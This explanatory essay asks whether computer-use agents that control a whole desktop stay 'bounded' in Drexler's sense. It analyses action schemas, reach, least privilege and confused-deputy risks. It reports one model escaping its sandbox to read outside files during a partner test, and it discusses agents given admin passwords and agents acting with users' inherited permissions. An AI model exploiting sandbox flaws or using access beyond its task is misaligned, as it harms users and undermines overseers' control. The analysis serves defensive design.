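# Computer-use agents and the limits of a narrow task: does control of the whole screen undo resource bounds?

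## Bounded AI services and agents that use a computer like a person

A computer-use agent is an AI system that does tasks in a web browser or on a full desktop by reading the screen and sending mouse and keyboard input. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to book a table for Friday, and the agent works until it finishes or gives up. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub all offer such agents or the models to build them.

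These products bear on an older argument about how to keep very capable AI manageable. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services, each doing a limited job with limited means. Booking a table is a limited job, but the agent's means are harder to call limited, since it works the same controls as the computer's owner and can open whatever the owner can unless something stops it. Whether such an agent is still a bounded service depends a good deal on whether "bounded" describes the job or the means.

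### What Drexler means by a service

Drexler thought a common model of advanced AI was a poor guide to what engineers were building, which was software that translated text, recognised faces, steered cars or played Go. Safety researchers had often modelled a superintelligent system as a single rational agent that picks its actions to maximise a utility function, a score over possible outcomes. They had taken that model from idealised accounts of human decision making.

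Drexler described such software as providing services, which he defined as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client can be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In a 2018 talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said more loosely that AI systems do something "that someone supposedly wants in bounded time with bounded resources". The proposal's full name is comprehensive AI services, where "comprehensive" refers to the whole collection of services. Because the collection includes the service of developing new services, it can take on any task, although no single service has to.

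Unlike a bounded service, an agent with open-ended goals pursues as much as possible of something, indefinitely. This gives it a reason to keep itself running, become more intelligent and acquire resources, because these help with almost any open-ended goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls them convergent instrumental goals, and much of the worry about superintelligence is based on them. They don't help a system whose job ends when it delivers a result, and Drexler argued that pursuing them would make a service worse at its job.

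Drexler's standard example is translation. The system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and the task ends. In the talk, he said he would like the translator to know everything about the world and about human beings, since translating a chemistry book takes knowledge of chemistry and translating a novel takes some understanding of people's motives. He still describes it as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. So a bounded service can be as knowledgeable and intelligent as anyone likes.

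A service can also be an agent. When a questioner at the talk asked at what point services turn into agents, Drexler answered that many of them are agents already, beginning with self-driving cars, which have to plan and make decisions. They stay within his model because they pursue "bounded tasks with bounded goals". In the report he extended the point to systems that learn human-like skills through open-ended exploration, since the skills can be general while each use of them is specific. A computer-use agent's versatility or ability to act therefore doesn't by itself rule it out as a service.

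The report has bounds on several different things:

- The objective should have limits "in space, time, and scope", so that distant and long-term effects add nothing to the system's success.
- Developers should attach a cost to the resources the system uses and to effects outside its task.
- They can restrict information at the system's boundary, because a system cannot do a task that requires information it never receives. They can also decide whether it keeps any memory from one episode to the next.
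- The system's competence should shrink to fit the job. An efficient translator, Drexler wrote, will never plan a route for a vehicle, since spare abilities cost something and optimisation removes them.

Current computer-use agents are hardly narrow in ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, advertises one model for computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. If such an agent is bounded while it fills in a form, something other than a lack of ability must bound it.

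Drexler thought the services model still left some risks. In the report, he warned that flexible action in "the world of human information" brings risks that a theorem prover does not, including political manipulation. In the talk, he said that a reinforcement learner (a system trained by trial and reward) leads to "some nasty scenarios" if it has open-ended access to read from and write to the internet, a goal of maximising money and no checks.

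### Agents that work through the screen

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that carry out a user's instructions themselves. It excludes chatbots that only advise a human, even if they consult outside tools. In one of its examples, a phone user wants to propose meeting dates by email. A chatbot would only draft the message, while an agent would open the mail application, write the message and send it. The survey also includes agents that write code to drive an interface, on the grounds that running the code manipulates the software directly.

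Developers can also let a model act on a computer without using the screen, by giving it narrow tools. A narrow tool is a function with one purpose and fixed parameters, usually offered through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. A tool for creating calendar entries, for example, might accept a title, a date and a time. Whatever the model enters, the result is either a calendar entry or an error message, because the person who built the tool decided in advance what kinds of outcome were possible.

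A computer-use agent works instead through the graphical user interface (GUI). OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers the safety testing of an early agent, describes the GUI as "the buttons, menus, and text fields people see on a computer screen". The model receives a picture of the screen and replies with a primitive action, a single step such as clicking a certain point or typing a string. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the step and returns a new picture. Nobody has to write a calendar function for the agent, because it can use the calendar's existing buttons.

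OpenAI used supervised learning, which works from examples, to teach Operator to read screens and click accurately. It then used reinforcement learning to add reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events. None of this training ties the agent to a particular program or task, and developers intend the skills to be general. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) explained that the company was teaching its model Claude general computer skills "instead of making specific tools to help Claude complete individual tasks".

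Such an agent has to work out much of a task for itself. In Anthropic's example, the user asks it to fill out a form with data "from my computer and online". The agent checks a spreadsheet, moves the cursor to open a browser, finds the relevant web pages and enters what it has found. The user named neither the spreadsheet nor the pages. OpenAI makes a related distinction between a task, which is the user's goal, and the actions that fulfil it. If the task is to buy a pair of shoes, the actions are searching, going to the checkout and completing the purchase, and the agent picks most of them.

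One product often contains both kinds of access. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends a dedicated plugin or other structured connection when an application has one, and computer use when the agent has to inspect or operate the application visually. GitHub (2026) promotes computer use as a way to operate old software that has a graphical interface but no API. Screen control is valuable largely because it works where nobody has built a narrow tool.

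### From a sandbox to the user's own desktop

Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. Early customers were trying it on tasks of dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps, though Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised starting with low-risk work. Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, recalls that this version ran only inside a virtual computer, with a limited browser and a few sandboxed applications, meaning programs isolated from everything else.

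OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a research preview for a limited group of users. It used a browser for errands such as ordering groceries, booking reservations and buying event tickets. OpenAI trained it to refuse some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions.

During 2026 the agents moved onto people's own machines. In April, OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained the ability to operate Mac applications with its own cursor, and could run several agents in parallel while the user kept working, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). In June, Google added computer use to its Gemini 3.5 Flash model for developers who build agents for browsers, mobile apps and desktops, according to Abdullahi's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation* (2026).

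GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and OpenAI billed it as "the world's best computer use model". The tasks OpenAI suggests for it include handling online forms and customer records, and installing and testing software. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, the commercial appeal is that developers no longer have to build a separate API connection for every application. On 1 October GitHub added computer use to its Copilot assistant on macOS and Windows, in a public preview. Copilot asks before it takes control of an application, and the user can tell it always to allow that application. By the end of the month, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Computer Use* (2026), Claude could work on a user's computer while the user was elsewhere, as long as the machine stayed awake with the app open.

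Furze judges that the problem of getting AI to use a computer is mostly solved. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, noted in September that having AI do this was still not a mainstream part of working on a computer for most people.

The move from virtual machine to personal desktop matters here at least as much as the gain in skill. The same click that could land on a blank document in an isolated word processor in the 2024 beta can land on "send" in someone's own account when the agent runs on their laptop.

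### Four things that can be bounded

When someone calls an agent bounded, the word may describe any of the following:

1. The task as worded. "Renew my two library books" names a result, and once the agent has it, it can stop. "Keep my finances in good shape" does not.
2. The actions available. This is the agent's action space, the set of steps it can send at any moment. A mouse and a keyboard give it a short list of types of step.
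3. The effects within reach. An agent's reach is everything that some sequence of its actions could bring about from where it starts, whether or not the task calls for any of it.
4. The resources consumed. These are the time, computation and money that the agent uses up before it stops or somebody stops it.

An agent can be bounded in one of these ways and not in another. An agent given the library books task, ten minutes and a few cents' worth of computation is tightly bounded in both task and consumption, but if its browser is also signed in to the owner's email, it can message every contact. Conversely, an agent told to improve the world and left running for a year on a machine with a blank disk, no accounts and no network has an unbounded task and uses a lot of electricity, but it can affect almost nothing.

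The distinctions hardly arise with Drexler's translator. The task is to translate a page of text, the only available action is to produce text, the only direct effect is that the text exists, and the computation ends when the page is done. Someone who reasons from that example can use "bounded" to describe the task, actions, effects and computation all at once.

The word "resources" is ambiguous in a similar way. A resource bound can limit what a system consumes, such as processor time, or what it can command, such as information and access. Drexler has both in mind, since he wants to charge systems for the resources they use and also to withhold information at their boundaries. An agent working on someone's desktop uses up processor time, but it can use a signed-in email account any number of times without depleting it. In the list above, accounts and information therefore count towards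 the effects within reach.

Drexler's examples suggest that a system can have a wide reach and still be a service in his sense. He counts a self-driving car as a service because its task and goals are bounded, even though it can kill people. By that standard, a computer-use agent sent to renew library books arguably counts too. His frightening example is a money-maximising learner with open access to the internet, an open-ended goal and no checks. The library agent may well have the same access through an ordinary browser, but it does not have an open-ended goal.

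Neither example shows whether a narrow task and a cap on resource use are enough to confine what such an agent does, or whether confining it requires limits on what it can access.

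## How a few mouse and keyboard actions reach most software functions

A computer-use agent can do only a few kinds of thing, such as click, drag, scroll, press a key, type text or wait. This short list of actions doesn't make the agent bounded, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor. The same click can close a window or pay an invoice.

### From screenshot to action and back

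Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, works through the request "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop". The agent handles it in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the actions it may use.
2. The model replies with one or more actions. The first is often a request for a screenshot, since the model can't yet see anything.
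3. The harness carries out the actions on a real or virtual machine and returns the results, which are a picture for a screenshot and a short "OK" for most other actions.
4. The model examines the results and either chooses further actions, which sends the loop back to step 3, or replies in plain text, which ends it.

In Anthropic's example, the model sees the desktop, clicks at (512, 742) to open a browser and requests a new screenshot. The coordinates are pixel positions counted from the top left corner of the screenshot. The model might then send three actions together: a click at (640, 60), the typed text "pictures of cats" and another screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if one fails, because the text goes into whatever field the click has selected.

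OpenAI's *Computer use*, the equivalent guide for its own models, describes the same loop and likens the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, a paper on training such agents, put the model's part in a single line:

a ~ Π(· | I, o, h)

Here Π is the model's policy, its way of choosing actions. It takes the instruction I, the latest observation o and the history h, and produces the next action or batch of actions a.

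The instruction to click at (640, 60) gives the harness only a position, not the purpose of the click, and the effect depends on the software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents, lists window layout, timing and passing notifications among the things that can change a click's meaning. If a notification slides over the search box just after the screenshot is taken, the click lands on the notification.

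### What the model can send

Anthropic's current toolset has 17 actions, which fit in a short table.

| Action | What the model supplies |
|---|---|
| Left, right, middle, double or triple click | A point on the screen and, if needed, a key to hold down, such as Shift |
| Drag | A start point and an end point |
| Move the cursor | A point |
| Press or release the left button | Nothing |
| Scroll | A direction and a number of clicks of the wheel |
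| Type | Any string of text |
| Press a key | A key or combination such as Ctrl+S, and up to 100 repeats |
| Hold a key | A key and a time of up to 300 seconds |
| Wait | A time of up to 300 seconds |
| Take a screenshot, zoom in, or report the cursor's position | Nothing, except the region to zoom in on |

OpenAI's built-in version has nine actions: click, double click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move and take a screenshot. Both are structured schemas, so every reply has to name an action from the list and fill in its parameters, and the harness can reject anything else.

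Other developers have the model write code. PyAutoGUI is a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys, so a model can write `pyautogui.click(512, 742)` where a structured schema would have a click and two numbers. The two are equivalent for a single click, but if the harness runs whatever Python the model writes, the program can also repeat steps, run steps conditionally, read files and open network connections without moving the mouse. OpenAI recommends code for jobs that need loops or conditional logic, and trained GPT-5.4 to combine code with visual control. It also advises developers to expose only the helper functions that the model needs.

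A harness can borrow PyAutoGUI's notation without running arbitrary code. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test that covers several operating systems. The agent writes its clicks in PyAutoGUI style, and the harness checks each one and translates it into, for example, a tap on Android or a system call on Windows.

Hybrid schemas add a shell, a program that runs text commands. The agent that Yu and colleagues built can use `computer.click` at one step and get back a screenshot, then use `shell.exec` at the next and get back text. Anthropic's introductory example also includes a shell and a text editor with the mouse and keyboard, and the company notes that Claude typically uses them together.

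### Why counting the actions misleads

The number of inputs an agent can send can be a misleading measure of its freedom. Yu and colleagues describe pointer positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 along each side of the screen, whatever its resolution. With about 1,000 positions along each side, there are about a million possible left clicks and about 10³⁰ possible sequences of five left clicks.

A narrow tool for booking meeting rooms might have three parameters, which select one of 10 rooms, one of 20 days and one of 8 time slots. That makes 10 × 20 × 8 = 1,600 possible calls, far fewer than a million possible clicks. This difference seems to capture what people mean when they call the tool narrow.

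The comparison no longer holds if we count only clicks that do different things. Suppose the screen shows 50 buttons, each 100 units wide and 40 high. Each button covers 4,000 points, and clicking any of them has the same effect. The buttons cover 200,000 of the million points, and clicking the other 800,000 does nothing, so the agent has only 50 different clicks. If the same 50 buttons stay on the screen, there are about 310 million ways to press five of them in a row, while the booking tool allows about 10¹⁶ sequences of five calls. By this count, the narrow tool gives the agent over 30 million times as many choices as the screen.

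Free text distorts the count even more. If the booking tool also accepts a 100-character note made up of letters and spaces, there are more than 10¹⁴³ possible notes, far above the figure for five clicks. Yet each call still books one room for one slot and attaches a note.

### A definition of reach

A better measure starts with the effects of actions. Here, a state is the complete condition of the computer and everything connected to it, including the files, open windows, settings and contents of any online service the computer can contact. An action either changes the state or leaves it as it was.

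Let s be the state in which the agent starts, and let R₀(s) be the set that contains only s. To get R₁(s), add every state that one action could produce from s. To get R₂(s), add every state that one more action could produce from any of those. In general,

Rₖ₊₁(s) = Rₖ(s) ∪ {t : some action could turn a state in Rₖ(s) into t}.

Rₖ(s) is then the agent's reach within k actions. The word "could" is needed because the same action can have different results. For example, a website sometimes fails to load.

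The definition solves two of the problems with the count. A click on empty background produces no new state, so it does not increase reach. Clicking any of the 4,000 points on one button leads to the same state, which appears in the set only once.

Reach can still be a very large set, since every different note in the booking tool makes a different state, so it is more useful to ask what the set contains than how large it is. Let H be the states that the computer's owner wants to rule out, such as those in which the owner's documents are gone. If Rₖ(s) and H have no states in common, the agent can't delete the documents in k actions, however large Rₖ(s) is. For the booking tool, the two sets don't overlap at any k, provided that the booking service treats the note only as text. For an agent on an ordinary Windows desktop, they overlap within a few actions. With the documents folder open,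 Ctrl+A selects everything, Shift+Delete opens a prompt to delete it permanently, and Return confirms.

By the same reasoning, if an agent can reproduce each action of another schema in at most m actions of its own, it can reach whatever that schema reaches in k actions in at most m × k. An agent with a keyboard can reproduce a shell command by opening a terminal, which is a window that accepts such commands, then typing the command and pressing Return. A separate shell tool saves the agent steps but adds few new effects, as long as the tool runs on the same machine with the same permissions. Free-form Python adds more if the harness runs it somewhere else, such as on the developer's computer, because the agent can then affect a machine that isn't on its screen.

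Removing some of an agent's actions can also leave it able to do nearly everything it could before. Anthropic lets developers withhold individual actions, so a developer could remove typing and key presses and leave only the mouse. But most operating systems include an on-screen keyboard for people who can't use a physical one, and an agent that opens it can write any sentence by clicking one letter at a time.

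### What typing opens

A desktop agent gets most of its reach from typing commands. A typical computer has at least four places where typed text gives access to far more functions than the visible buttons do.

In most browsers, Ctrl+L selects the address bar, and the agent can then type an address and press Return. With these three actions, it can go from a half-finished form on one website to any other website that the network allows. An address can also carry information out, since whoever runs the site receives the text of the request. OpenAI's guide accordingly counts visiting an address that contains sensitive data as transmitting that data, just like typing it into a form.

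Desktops also have a search box that finds programs and settings by name. An agent can type "firewall" there and reach the computer's network defences in a few clicks. OpenAI wants a user to confirm actions such as changing system security settings or the computer's password. An agent performs these actions with the same kinds of clicks and typing it uses to fill in a form.

A terminal gives an agent even wider reach, because it can start nearly any program on the machine, including those with no window or buttons. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how a harmless task can lead an agent to use one. They asked their agent to install and apply a desktop theme called Orchis. The agent had only mouse and keyboard actions, and its model was small by current standards, with nine billion parameters. It found the theme on a website and downloaded it. At step 34 it was unpacking the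 files in a terminal, at step 38 it was changing the system's settings with a typed command, and by step 47 the theme was in place. Each step was a reasonable way to do the job, but a request to change how the desktop looks had taken the agent through the browser, the file system, the terminal and the settings.

Finally, many applications let users write scripts. Spreadsheets run macros, and browsers have a console that runs code on the page. A script can contain a loop, so an agent can change ten thousand cells by typing one string and pressing one key. The number of actions an agent takes is therefore a weak guide to how much it changes.

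Programmers built address bars, terminals and script editors so that users could do things the programmers had not thought of. A browser, for example, opens pages that didn't exist when it was released. A desktop agent can therefore do more than the buttons on the desktop offer, and a few types of action are enough to reach most of what the software can do.

### Where reach ends

An agent that can do most of what the software can do is still limited by that software. It can't send an email from a computer with no network connection, or open a program that the computer doesn't have and the agent can't download. Its reach also depends on which accounts are signed in. Anthropic's reference set-up gives the agent a Linux desktop inside a container, a sealed-off part of the host computer, with Firefox, LibreOffice, text editors and a file manager. Without a network, the worst the agent could normally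 do there is damage the contents of the container, which the developer can delete.

Screen control can be as restrictive as a narrow tool. Suppose a museum terminal's browser shows a single page, with no address bar and no way to leave. A visitor or an agent with full use of the mouse and keyboard could do little more than what the page offers. The mouse and keyboard actions are the same as on an office laptop, and only the software and the starting state differ.

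A narrow tool can also have a wide reach. Zhu and Cai observe that an API can expose an operation with serious consequences, and that a short call may affect a live bank or hospital. A tool with two parameters, an account number and an amount, can empty a company's bank account in one call. A tool whose only parameter is a shell command can be as broad as a terminal.

Zhu and Cai warn that a series of permitted calls may produce a result that nobody would have permitted. For example, the booking tool can make only 1,600 different bookings, but an agent that makes all of them has taken every room in the building for 20 days. If that state belongs in H, limiting the tool to three parameters doesn't exclude it.

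The designer of a narrow tool can work out its reach by reading the code and listing the kinds of thing it changes, and the service behind it can check each call's parameters and keep a record. Nobody has such a list for a laptop with a browser, an office suite and a terminal, and it would go out of date when the owner installed another program. OpenAI's guide describes the reach of computer use by comparison, as the same sites, forms and workflows a person can reach. An agent with both a narrow tool and the screen has the reach of both, so a careful limit in the tool does little if the agent can get the same result by clicking. Zhu and Cai make this point about agents that fall back on the screen when a tool won't do, since the fallback can bypass the controls.

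### What an agent can manage

Reach in this sense is nominal, because it includes anything that some sequence of actions would bring about, even if nobody could find the sequence. For example, an account protected by a random 12-character password is within reach in a few actions, since an agent could type the password. But with 94 possible characters in each place, there are about 5 × 10²³ candidates, and no agent is going to guess the right one.

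An agent's effective reach is smaller. It consists of the states that the agent reaches within k actions, with at least some chosen probability, when asked to. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has only about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, if its errors are independent. Better models enlarge effective reach even when the computer stays the same.

Nominal reach can also turn out to be larger than anyone had thought. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, describes a test by an outside partner in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Those files had been reachable through the flaw before any model found it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

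Benchmarks measure a sample of what agents can do in practice. OSWorld, released in 2024, has 369 tasks in real applications, run on resettable virtual machines. At launch, the best agent completed under 12.2% of them, while people completed 72.4%. Claude scored about 15% when Anthropic opened its beta that October. OpenAI's agent reached 38.1% in January 2025, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable for automating an operating system. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, according to figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers.

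With the old tasks close to solved, researchers have moved to OSWorld 2.0. It has 108 long tasks on a live Ubuntu Linux machine, which the agent operates through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each task has a set of weighted checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of credit that the agent earns, and the strict score is the share of tasks in which it satisfies every checkpoint. In September 2026 Anthropic published these results, averaged over five runs with at most 500 steps per task:

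| Model | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |

The same month, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. These are probably partial scores, since they are close to Anthropic's partial scores and far above its strict ones. The benchmark's makers have revised the tasks more than once, so small differences between the two companies' figures mean little. Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists better computer use among the improvements.

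Agents' skill also varies by platform. In November, Shen and colleagues published results for 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, including some that involve both a desktop and a phone. Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the models, averaging 68.5% compared with 77.3% for people. It beat people on Linux, as did GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. The best model score was 54.2% on macOS and 41.7% on iOS, where people scored 33.5 points higher. Macs don't obviously offer agents fewer functions than Linux machines do, so the gap is mostly in skill.

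A low score does not limit how much an agent can change on a machine. Fable 5.1 satisfied every checkpoint in 41.7% of its runs and earned 77.9% of the credit overall. The runs that missed at least one checkpoint must therefore have earned about 62% of the credit on average. In a typical failure, then, the agent has changed a good deal on the machine and got some of it wrong. These mistakes stay on a person's own laptop, which isn't reset afterwards the way a benchmark machine is.

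## Whose permissions the agent acts with

Suppose an employee asks a computer-use agent to download last month's phone bill and attach it to the expenses form. The task is narrow and ends once the bill is attached. The agent's authority is everything that the accounts, open sessions and permissions around it allow it to do along the way.

On the employee's own computer, the agent usually gets this authority without anyone deciding to grant it. When the employee signed in to the phone company's site last week, the site gave the browser a session cookie, a secret string that the browser sends back with every later request. The browser also sends it when the agent opens the site, so the company's server treats the agent as the customer. If the session has expired, the browser may fill in a saved password, and the agent only has to click "Sign in". The agent can also open the employee's files,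 because it works through programs that run under the employee's account.

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), Microsoft researchers Jones, Severi and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator and several other agents by attacking them. In the typical deployment they describe, the agent works inside the user's trusted session with the cookies already in place. The user doesn't have to sign in again between tasks, and nothing adjusts the agent's permissions to the task.

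### One task, three sets of permissions

The employee could give the same instruction, word for word, to an agent in any of these set-ups:

- The agent has two narrow tools. One takes a month and returns that month's phone bill, and the other attaches a bill to the employee's open expenses claim.
- The agent has a fresh browser on a separate virtual machine, signed in to the phone company and the expenses system and nothing else.
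- The agent has the employee's whole desktop.

The table shows what it could affect in each, assuming fairly ordinary websites.

| | Two narrow tools | Browser signed in to the two sites | Whole desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone account | Read any month's bill | Read bills and call records, pay, change the plan or cancel it | The same as with the browser |
| Expenses system | Attach bills to the open claim | Edit, submit or delete any of the employee's claims | The same as with the browser |
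| Other websites | Nothing | Use public pages, without an account | Use every account with an open session or saved password, such as email or a bank |
| Files | Nothing except the bills | Files on the virtual machine | Read, change or delete whatever the employee can |
| Computer settings | Nothing | Settings of the virtual machine | Whatever the employee can change |

Even with only the two tools, the agent can do more than the task requires, such as fetching the bill for the wrong month, but the worst result is a claim with the wrong bills on it. With the browser, the agent could cancel the employee's phone contract, and on the desktop it could also email the bill to a customer or delete the tax records. Someone who knows only the instruction can't tell which of these is possible.

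### The least set of privileges

The principle of least privilege is much older than computer-use agents. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of eight design principles for systems that many people share. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of their examples, an airline's reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but may not print the full passenger list.

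The main reason given for the rule is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even if everyone involved is honest and competent. If someone misuses a privilege, the rule also narrows the investigation to the few programs that held it.

For the phone bill, the agent needs permission only to read one document in the phone account and add one attachment to one claim. An agent on the desktop has far more permissions than that. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* that computer-use agents violate least privilege because their permissions are comparable to the user's own.

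Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to start from no access and add permissions, instead of starting from full access and adding prohibitions. They reasoned that mistakes are easier to notice under the first approach. If the employee forgets to give the agent access to the expenses system, the agent gets stuck and the employee soon finds out. An agent that inherits the whole desktop starts from full access, so if the employee forgets to block the bank, everything still seems to work.

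A serious practical objection to applying the rule here is that the least set of permissions depends on what the job requires, and nobody may know that until the agent has done it. The expenses system might reject the bill because the file is too large, so that the agent needs a program to shrink it. The phone company might email a one-time code before it shows the bill. An agent with exactly the permissions that seemed necessary at the start would fail in both cases, and much of the appeal of computer use is that it copes with steps nobody planned for. Saltzer and Schroeder thought of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A designer who breaks one should check whether the resulting danger matters.

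### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The employee's cookies are an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. For example, when a program on a Unix computer opens a file, it gives the file's name, and the system checks which account the program is running under to decide whether to open it. The program never specifies which permission to use or why.

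The agent is in the same position on the web. When it clicks a link, the browser attaches the cookie for whichever site the link leads to, even if the agent meant to open the phone company's site and clicked a link to the bank by mistake.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the classic account of how this goes wrong, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory where the statistics were kept. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the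 compiler overwrote the records.

The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it worked with authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not keep them apart. It should have used the company's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

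Hardy considered having the compiler check the file name first, but this doesn't work well because the directory held other sensitive files, more might be added, and some customers might have legitimate reasons to write there. The engineers then added a way for the compiler to specify which of its two authorities it was using, and soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy also notes that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission.

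A computer-use agent can become a confused deputy without any malice. Suppose the expenses form has a button labelled "Attach statement". On a virtual machine that contains only the phone bill, an agent that looks for a file matching the label will attach the bill. On the employee's desktop, the same agent may search for "statement", find last month's bank statement and send it to the employer. The employer's form supplied the description of the file, and the employee's permissions opened it. The agent's behaviour is the same in both places, and as with the compiler, it became wrong when the permissions grew. (An attacker can also write such a description on purpose, which is the basis of prompt injection.)

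Hardy's solution was a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a thing and permits its holder to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. Miller and colleagues argue more generally that deputies get confused when one party names a thing and another party's authority is used to open it, which can't happen if a name always comes with the authority to use what it names. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capability systems differ fundamentally from ones that look up permissions in a list.

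Browsers already do something like this for uploads. A website can't read a visitor's disk, but it can open a file picker. When the visitor selects a file, the site receives only that file. Selecting the file both identifies it and gives the site permission to have it. But this protects the visitor only if the visitor makes the selection. An agent controlling an employee's desktop can also operate the picker, and can choose any file the employee could.

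The protection that capabilities give also depends on how a program uses them. Miller and colleagues warn that a deputy with separate keys can still get confused if it tries every key until a door opens. An agent does the same when it can't get into the expenses system with one saved password and tries the next.

### A click without a meaning

The operating system cannot easily make up for all this by refusing actions that have nothing to do with phone bills, because little of an action's meaning is left by the time it reaches the system. This is a problem even if the system checks every access to every object, as Saltzer and Schroeder asked.

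Say the phone company's page has a "Download bill" button at (880, 410) and a "Submit payment" button at (1010, 410). The agent misjudges the position and clicks the second. Several pieces of software handle the click, and each has different information about it:

- The harness has the employee's instruction, the latest screenshot and the coordinates that the model chose.
- The operating system has a click at (1010, 410) in a browser window, in the employee's login session.
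- The browser has the button at that point and the code that the page runs when someone clicks it.
- The phone company's server has a request to pay the bill from the saved card, with a valid cookie.

Only the server can determine with certainty that the click makes a payment, but it has no information about the agent's task, which was to download a document. The operating system has neither piece of information and can distinguish the two buttons only by their positions on the screen, 130 pixels apart.

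Existing permissions don't help much, because people wrote them for other purposes. File permissions specify which accounts may open a file. Other permissions apply to applications, as when GitHub's Copilot requests permission to control a particular program. But permission to control the browser covers both buttons and every other site the browser can open. The phone company's rules apply to customers, and this customer is allowed to pay. Each check can work as designed and still let the payment through, because none of them tests whether the payment is part of the task.

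Gong and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to write security rules for agents. API functions and text commands come with specifications of what they do, but graphical applications generally don't. The researchers therefore had to work out what each button does from its event handler, the code that runs after a click. They needed the application's code to do this, and an outsider doesn't have the code for the phone company's server.

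The records are also less informative when an agent acts as the employee. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for whatever a system grants permissions to, and define it as "the unit of accountability". Here the agent and the employee are one principal. Jones and colleagues found that the services an agent uses can't reliably distinguish its actions from the user's, so when an agent pays a phone bill, the phone company's log will show that the customer paid.

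### An administrator password for every task

Developers sometimes give agents even more authority than an ordinary user session has. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents can undo their own mistakes and includes the standing instructions given to each model. For the OSWorld benchmark, the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 include the computer's password for use with `sudo`, which runs commands with an administrator's rights. They also contain the line "You can act without asking for confirmation." The instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models include the password too.

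This is reasonable on a benchmark's resettable machines, where nobody is available to answer questions and a few tasks may involve installing software. But the instructions are the same for every task, so an agent that only has to correct a spreadsheet can also create user accounts, switch off the firewall or erase the system.

Putting the password in the instructions in practice gives the agent access to all of this. Systems require an administrator's password so that the person at the keyboard must agree before anything changes the whole machine, and these instructions let the agent make such changes without that agreement.

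The GPT-5.4 instructions also tell the agent to stay in the website or application already open for the task when possible. This may well influence what the agent does, but it doesn't remove any of its permissions. If someone copied the same text into an agent for office laptops, that agent would have control of the whole computer while doing the phone-bill task.

### Whether a right can leak

A list of an agent's current permissions can also be incomplete because some permissions let their holder obtain others. If the employee signs the agent in to email so that it can read the phone company's one-time code, the agent can also reset the password of any account that sends its reset links to that address. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a certain file. This requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara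 can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on.

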